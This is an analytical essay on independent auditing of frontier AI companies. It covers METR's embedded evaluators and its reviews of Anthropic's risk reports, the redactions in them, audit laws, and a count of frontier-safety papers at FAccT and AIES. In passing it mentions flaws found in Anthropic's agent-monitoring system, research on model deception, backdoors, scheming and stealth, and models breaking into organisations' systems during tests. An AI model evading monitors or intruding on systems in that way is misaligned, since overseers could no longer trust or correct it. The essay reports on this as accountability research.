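There had been two pilots. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI-safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which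 were often unreliable. The first pilot is good evidence that a small team can find real faults, but the second shows that calling an audit "embedded" guarantees little about the auditors' access.

Charnock and colleagues therefore wanted the terms agreed in advance. They recommended that:

- evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar work, with the company giving its reasons for any refusal
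- the assessment run continuously, and cover at least the monitoring of in-house agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the alignment of the models
- evaluators publish a detailed report at least every three months, and decide what it concludes
- the company be able to redact sensitive information but not bad news, with the evaluators stating whether the redactions matter
- a named senior employee answer for the company's response, and serious unresolved problems go to the board

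Reports to a government body would come later, as the practice matured. Until then, a board could hear a serious warning and do nothing, and the evaluators' main recourse would be the next public report.

Companies worry that evaluators working in their offices may overhear trade secrets or come across something that exposes the company to a lawsuit, and that helping evaluators will take up staff time. Vetting, supervision and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor would reduce the risk to trade secrets.

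Embedding evaluators in a company also strains their independence, because people who share an office and a canteen with the company's staff may become reluctant to embarrass them. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators and named METR as an example. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered "No". METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also houses some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also argued that METR was too small for the task and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

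The Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models. This partly answers the concern about money, because METR avoids the conflict of interest that troubled New York's hiring auditors, whose clients paid them. The concern about authority is harder to answer. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but an AI company can send its evaluators away, which a bank can't do with its supervisor.

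Anthropic announced the details on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company laptops, desks and access to internal tools, roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Irene Solaiman, whose scale of release opened the discussion at FAccT in 2023, now leads policy at the AI company Hugging Face. She said evaluators needed expertise and tests that others could repeat, as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

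### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic is the fullest public example of an outside check on a frontier developer. Anthropic periodically publishes a risk report that argues, with evidence, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews parts of it.

| Review published | Question | What METR used | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 8 | Is there very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research? | The February report and some non-public material | Yes, but the report's evidence was inadequate |
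| October 20 | Is the risk from misaligned models low? | The internal version of the August report | Probably, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| November 5 | Is the risk from automated research low? | The private August report and extensive internal data | Yes, but the models may have crossed a warning threshold |
| November 5 | Has Anthropic's progress sped up, and is AI the cause? | Internal data and staff interviews | Progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI |

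In May, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff about how they used Claude Opus 4.6, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion about the model's risk on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was lighter and based only on the internal report. The three reviewers thought the risk was low, but that Anthropic's case fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. They also doubted that the company's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders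 would suppose.

METR had far more resources for the reports it published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, and they held about 15 interviews. That is roughly six person-months for one narrow question. Stein and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that the main tests of a single high-risk model would take 40 to 400 person-months.

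Anthropic showed the team figures on the computing power used at each stage of training, test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. METR used these to estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

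The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. On this index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and made the later rise look steeper.

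METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The researchers ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, but they could not directly measure AI's share. The result also applies to tasks that software can grade. Progress on vaguer work, such as deciding which research to pursue, may have been slower.

### What the public was not shown

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe most of the redacted material in general terms.

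METR also concluded that it saw no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration. This matters a great deal if AI is increasingly building its own successors, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic had redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. Outsiders can check the arithmetic on the benchmark index but must take METR's word for much of the rest. Even the hidden evidence may not settle the question, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

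The reviews also make it possible to compare what a developer told the public with what it wrote privately. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible as a best guess, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

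METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Chan and Huamani reported that METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Mowshowitz quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR as writing that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic sets such thresholds itself, and the contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold" for automated research among the changes since the previous report.

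These reviews suggest that public documents are weak evidence about a developer's risks, even when the developer discloses more than its competitors and nothing in the documents is plainly false. In both October and November, evaluators who saw the fuller version were more worried about some part of it than a public reader would have been. Both cases involve the same company, which volunteered for the scrutiny, so they don't show much about how far public documents differ from fuller versions at other companies.

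How much an auditor may publish has depended on the contract. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions. For the November reports, it could redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic has less control over what the embedded team publishes, as the journalist Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported in *Anthropic Allows Independent Researchers to Look "Under the Hood"*. Anthropic gave up its veto and can demand redactions only in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

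*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity six weeks before the November reports, argues that even good terms of this kind would leave a basic problem. An auditor verifies a claim against a standard, but AI companies don't yet make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of a model, and there is no settled way to measure that risk. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't debate it and develop such standards, and everyone else has to rely on the judgement of the people who saw it.

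Anthropic replied to this kind of concern in its October announcement, saying that some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as computing power and training details, is commercially sensitive. The first reason is strong for tests involving weapons. The second is harder to assess in the November case, because keeping training methods from competitors might slow a dangerous race and would certainly protect Anthropic's lead.

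Audit findings can be shared with selected readers without being made public. Brundage and colleagues proposed a redacted report for the public and a full one for the board and, in some cases, regulators. Mowshowitz wanted Congress to see METR's unredacted findings and backed a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Kolt and colleagues suggested at AIES in 2024 that governments receive the most sensitive information about training. By 2026, the most detailed outside account of a frontier developer's research had gone to a non-profit that could not share most of the key evidence with anyone.

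### Who has to be audited

Most of this scrutiny is still voluntary. According to Anthropic, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, companies pledged in the accord to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company could therefore keep the pledge by hiring a firm that tests its models but never examines how the company is run.

| Rule | Force | What it requires of outsiders' scrutiny |
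|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Companies work with independent outside auditors or evaluators |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Independent evaluators test the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | State law | Large developers disclose what part third parties played in their risk assessments |
| Illinois's SB 315 | State law | Large developers have an independent audit every year |

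Illinois's law comes closest to a duty to be audited. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Charnock and colleagues explained that developers must also hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with that part of the law. This gives the auditor a definite standard, which Cotra found lacking elsewhere. But a company writes its own framework, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a weak one. The EU's rules mainly concern tests of the model itself, so they require closer scrutiny of the model than Illinois's law does, but less of the company.

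A federal law could replace the state duties. The FRONTIER Act is one proposal before Congress, and a draft bill by Anthropic leaked in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some respects and weaker in others. The draft would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz doubted it was better than no bill. Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate, objected that it would also make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, and defended its wider record by citing its support for California's law. If Congress overrode the state laws without requiring audits itself, Illinois's annual audit could disappear, leaving only the promises American developers made in the White House Accord.

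## What the conferences took up and what they left out

METR published its reviews of Anthropic directly rather than through a conference. By then, FAccT and AIES had been accepting papers on frontier models for more than three years. Counting those papers under each of the ten lines of work in the frontier-safety agenda shows how far the conferences had taken up the agenda by the end of 2025.

### Nineteen papers

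A paper counts if its main subject is one of the ten lines of work and it concerns general-purpose AI or the computing power behind it. It doesn't have to mention catastrophe, since people want access and disclosure for many reasons. Each paper counts once, under the closest line of work. The rule leaves out student posters, critiques of the agenda, and papers about testing or regulating AI in general.

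The count covers FAccT's *List of accepted papers* for 2024 and 2025, dblp's *AIES 2024*, the AIES 2025 programme guide, and about seven-eighths of the FAccT 2023 contents on dblp. It leaves out AIES 2023 and both 2026 programmes. The 2026 gap matters most, because FAccT alone accepted 325 papers that year, including *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which would have counted. The classification relies mostly on titles, so it will miss papers whose titles don't suggest their subject.

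| Line of work | FAccT | AIES | Total | Doubtful cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External access | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Reporting and disclosure | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Tests for deception and test recognition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Safety frameworks and safety cases | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Internal deployment and automated AI research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
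| Security of model weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring of agents | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| International agreements and computing power | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Loss of human control | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 11 | 19 | 14 |

Fourteen of the 19 are papers whose arguments are familiar by now, such as those on black-box access, flaw disclosure and biological risk. The other five, all from AIES, are:

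- a history of how open OpenAI has been about its GPT models, by Zhihan Xu and Eni Mustafaraj (2024)
- *Compute North vs. Compute South*, on how unevenly countries could govern AI through computing power, by Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues (2024)
- *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Carson Ezell and colleagues (2025)
- *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Rauno Arike and colleagues (2025)
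- a paper asking whether AI companies kept their voluntary commitments to the White House, by Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025)

The last of these is the only entry under safety frameworks. It is listed there because a promise to a government is closer to a framework than to anything else on the list.

The total of four papers on dangerous-capability evaluations also relies on a broad definition of the category. Two are the wargame studies, which tested what models chose to do more than what they could do. The other two are Goldstein and Sastry's framework for judging misuse and the review of biological risk by Peppin and colleagues. None of the four includes a new test of whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

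Eleven of the 19 papers date from 2024. At AIES, such papers fell from eight of 150 accepted that year (5%) to three of 238 in 2025 (1%). With so few papers, the fall could be due to a few authors choosing another venue, but AIES has tripled in size since 2023, and that growth clearly didn't come from frontier safety.

### The doubtful cases

A stricter or looser reader could move the totals, so it helps to see what the looser count would add.

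It would add four papers under reporting and disclosure: one on an adverse-event reporting system for all kinds of AI, one on disclosure as a way to make general-purpose AI fairer, one on "open washing" by makers of generative AI, and Bommasani's *Ecosystem Graphs*, which documents how models and products depend on one another. It would put two surveys under dangerous capabilities, one of red-teaming by Feffer and colleagues and one of safety tests by Rauh and colleagues, although both cover a much wider range of harms.

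The three doubtful papers on deception concern backdoors in language models, models that flatter their users, and a Turing test in which people could not tell GPT-4 from a human. A backdoored model hides something because someone planted it, and a model in a Turing test is given the task of passing for human. Neither case shows whether a model would mislead its developers for reasons of its own, which is what evaluators such as Apollo look for.

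The papers that might count as work on frameworks and safety cases are a survey of developers' acceptable-use policies and a FAccT 2025 paper on "argument-based" assurance. The assurance paper's method is close to that of a safety case, but the claim it supports is that a system is fair.

The agent papers would include Bent's on the definition of an agent and Saad Alqithami's on tracing responsibility through a network of agents. According to its abstract (AAAI, 2025), Alqithami's method detects harmful patterns of behaviour and adjusts the agents' goals or rules in response. In simulations of up to 100 agents, it prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in more than 90% of the configurations tested. The abstract doesn't link these agents to frontier models. The last doubtful case is a paper on what makes human oversight effective, which covers AI in general.

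Adding all 14 would raise the total to 33, but the rows for internal deployment with automated AI research and for the security of model weights would still be at zero. The closest title to model-weight security is an AIES 2024 paper on the security of ChatGPT's plug-ins, which is a different problem. The FAccT lists for 2024 and 2025 also have no title on safety cases for catastrophic risk, companies' safety frameworks, or scheming (a model secretly pursuing goals of its own).

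Subjects missing from the titles were sometimes discussed in papers about something else. Casper and colleagues discussed how to stop auditors from leaking weights, Siddiqui and colleagues found moderate agreement between American and Chinese documents on weight theft, and Chan and colleagues wanted visibility into agents that companies use only in-house. The agenda's ten lines also don't include licensing, so the tally leaves out Carpenter and Ezell's paper on approval regulation, which was plainly about frontier AI, and understates what AIES published on governing these models.

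### A small group of authors

Alan Chan is an author of four of the 19 papers, and Carson Ezell, Noam Kolt, David Krueger, Anka Reuel and Rishi Bommasani are each authors of three. Shared authors connect 14 of the papers into a single group, either directly or through other papers. For example, the biological-risk review shares Stephen Casper with the paper on black-box access, which shares Marius Hobbhahn with the paper on goal drift. The other five papers have no author in common with any other paper in the set.

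So the frontier papers are better evidence of one network's interest in these conferences than of a general change of direction. They also show that the conferences were willing to accept such work.

### Where the missing work appeared

Much of the work missing from FAccT and AIES came out as preprints or on organisations' own websites. Sheshadri and colleagues' tests of hidden behaviours are directly relevant to deception, METR assessed automated research at Anthropic, and the RUSI report on secure access covered how a model's weights might be stolen. Some of the rest appeared at machine-learning conferences. The ASPIRE proposal was at a NeurIPS workshop, and ICML accepts position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting an experiment.

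A newer venue is the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, or IASEAI, whose proceedings of July 2026 contain 58 papers. Among 25 of them, at least three address lines of work that are thin or absent in the tally:

- *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Mary Phuong and colleagues, on whether models can act unnoticed and understand their own circumstances
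- *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by Isaak Mengesha
- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues

Three of the 25 papers (12%) are frontier papers, compared with 1% at AIES in 2025. Most of the 25 would have suited FAccT, with subjects such as bias in recommendations, mental-health support and the EU's AI Act. At least seven of the 25 have an author who also appears on the FAccT or AIES lists used for the tally, but none of the three frontier papers does. The association has brought the two kinds of work into one volume, though their authors still come largely from separate groups. The volume also includes a paper about this separation, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller.

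AAAI, which co-sponsors AIES, gave alignment a special track at its main conference in Singapore in January 2026, according to dblp's *40th AAAI 2026*. Alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend. An author with a technical alignment paper could therefore reach more machine-learning researchers than at AIES while staying with the same association. The track's name describes its contents only loosely. One of the first papers listed presents a risk-aware alignment technique for language models, and the next is about making AI easier to explain.

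### Venue, reviewers, speed and secrecy

Authors' choice of venue explains much of what the conferences left out. Someone who has found a new way to detect deception wants the people who train models to read about it, and those people are more likely to attend a machine-learning conference. The connected group of 14 papers supports this explanation, since most of the frontier work at FAccT and AIES came from people who already knew the venues. But it leaves open why authors chose other venues, since they also avoid conferences where they expect their work to be poorly received.

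The lists omit rejected submissions, so it is hard to tell whether reviewers were reluctant to accept such papers. FAccT's rule against purely hypothetical work might have discouraged some authors. But the AIES call has no such rule, and the AIES programmes for 2024 and 2025 have the same three empty rows, so a formal exclusion can't fully explain the gaps.

Priorities may have worked more subtly, through how the conferences understood familiar words such as "alignment". Their programmes contain plenty of papers on alignment, including *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment*, on conflicting moral judgements, and *Decolonial AI Alignment*. One FAccT 2024 paper, *Collective Constitutional AI*, had four authors from Anthropic and used public input to decide how a language model should behave. Judging by their titles, these papers are about whose values a system should follow, whereas the frontier-safety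 agenda is concerned with whether people could still correct a system that stopped following any of them. The latest AIES call, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), describes AI systems as "infrastructural components" that shape governance, labour and social relations, which more readily encourages work on whose values to follow than on whether people could correct the system.

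A finding about a company's current safeguards could be obsolete by the time a conference published it. An AIES paper takes about five months to get from submission to presentation, whereas METR published its November findings a week after its team finished work at Anthropic. But this delay explains only why some results appear elsewhere first. The review of biological risk was a preprint for six months before FAccT published it, and researchers studying deception or safety frameworks could have released their work the same way.

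Secrecy best explains the two emptiest rows, which cover how companies use their unreleased models and how well they protect their weights. An outsider can't study either without the company's help, and the company may then control what gets published. METR could not publish most of its best evidence on automated research, so conference reviewers would have had little to check. Secrecy does not explain the gaps on safety frameworks, which companies publish, or on deception, which researchers can study in models that anyone may download. Scholars of law and organisations at AIES were well placed to analyse the frameworks. The absence of any title on them is the hardest gap to explain by anything except a difference in priorities.

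### Objections of principle

Some of that difference was deliberate. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, an AIES 2024 paper, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart examined the assumptions behind talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Two of them had studied the ethical values built into IQ tests and machine-learning benchmarks in a FAccT 2023 paper.

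Any attempt to define AGI shows the difficulty they point to, because somebody has to choose which tasks count and whose performance sets the standard. A definition based on paid work, for instance, gives no weight to raising one's own child. A forecast that AGI will arrive by a certain year depends on these choices, although it may look purely technical. If a research agenda starts from such a forecast, a small group's idea of intelligence can determine which dangers get attention.

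William Matthew Kennedy and Daniel Vargas Campos made a different objection at the same conference, in a paper whose title is its thesis, *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*. A taxonomy of harm is a standard list of the ways AI can hurt people, and vernacularizing it means putting it in the terms of the people who will use it. If a list included "loss of autonomy", for example, a teacher would need to know whether that covers a pupil who lets a chatbot write every first draft, and a nurse would need a different example.

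A study at AIES the next year gives this some support. Mowafak Allaham and colleagues compared news coverage of AI risks in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The countries' media emphasised different risks, and so did left- and right-leaning outlets in the United States. According to the abstract from AAAI, assessments centred on the technology overlook risks that come from its interaction with society. However, the risks people hear about in the news can differ from the risks they face.

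*Rethinking AI Safety* (FAccT 2025), by Juana Catalina Becerra Sandoval and Felicia Jing, draws "provocations" from the history of community-based practices of road and driver safety. Roads are a useful comparison because a car that passes every crash test can still kill someone at a badly designed crossing. Its safety also depends on the street, the driver, and the neighbours who campaign for a lower speed limit. Most of the frontier-safety agenda concerns the model and its developer, as if road safety were mostly about the car and its manufacturer. It offers much less to the people the model affects, beyond a procedure for reporting flaws.

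Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher who led the group that drafted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, gave the fullest statement of unease about the word "safety" in a keynote at AIES in 2025. She said AI ethics was at risk of "simply disappearing off the radar". By her account in the programme guide, the field produced abstract principles until about 2020. When people realised that these had little effect, they turned to technical methods for applying them, and the conversation moved from ethics to safety and from harm to risk. She called this worrying and wanted the field to return to why AI ethics matters and what a society needs to thrive with AI.

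### The reply from those who put catastrophic risk first

People who put catastrophic risk first can accept much of this. A model that helps someone spread a disease is dangerous whether or not it meets anyone's definition of AGI, and local knowledge would improve most safety work. Their disagreement is about what to do when a harm has not happened yet.

Road safety improved partly because crashes are common enough to study. Suppose instead that a technology has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills ten million people. On average that is 10,000 deaths a year, which would justify a large public effort if they happened steadily. But the chance that a whole decade passes without a disaster is

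$$(1 - 0.001)^{10} \approx 0.99$$

so the records would almost certainly show no deaths at all. A field that studies only documented harms would rank this technology among the safest. Communities can't learn from such a disaster by trial and error either, because the first error is the one they need to prevent.

The critics' best answer is to question the one in 1,000 figure. Nobody has a record from which to calculate it, and almost any probability can look urgent if the imagined disaster is large enough. Meanwhile, a biased hiring tool is turning people away today. This answer is stronger against research on a permanent loss of human control, which was still hypothetical in late 2026, than against research on weak control of agents, since models had by then broken into real organisations' systems during tests.

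Both sides also need access and honest records, which helps explain why seven of the 19 papers are about external access and disclosure. Weight security is a harder case, because measures that keep thieves away from a model can also keep out independent researchers. Researchers at FAccT and AIES have long had to work around corporate secrecy, so they would have had something to add on how to balance security with access.
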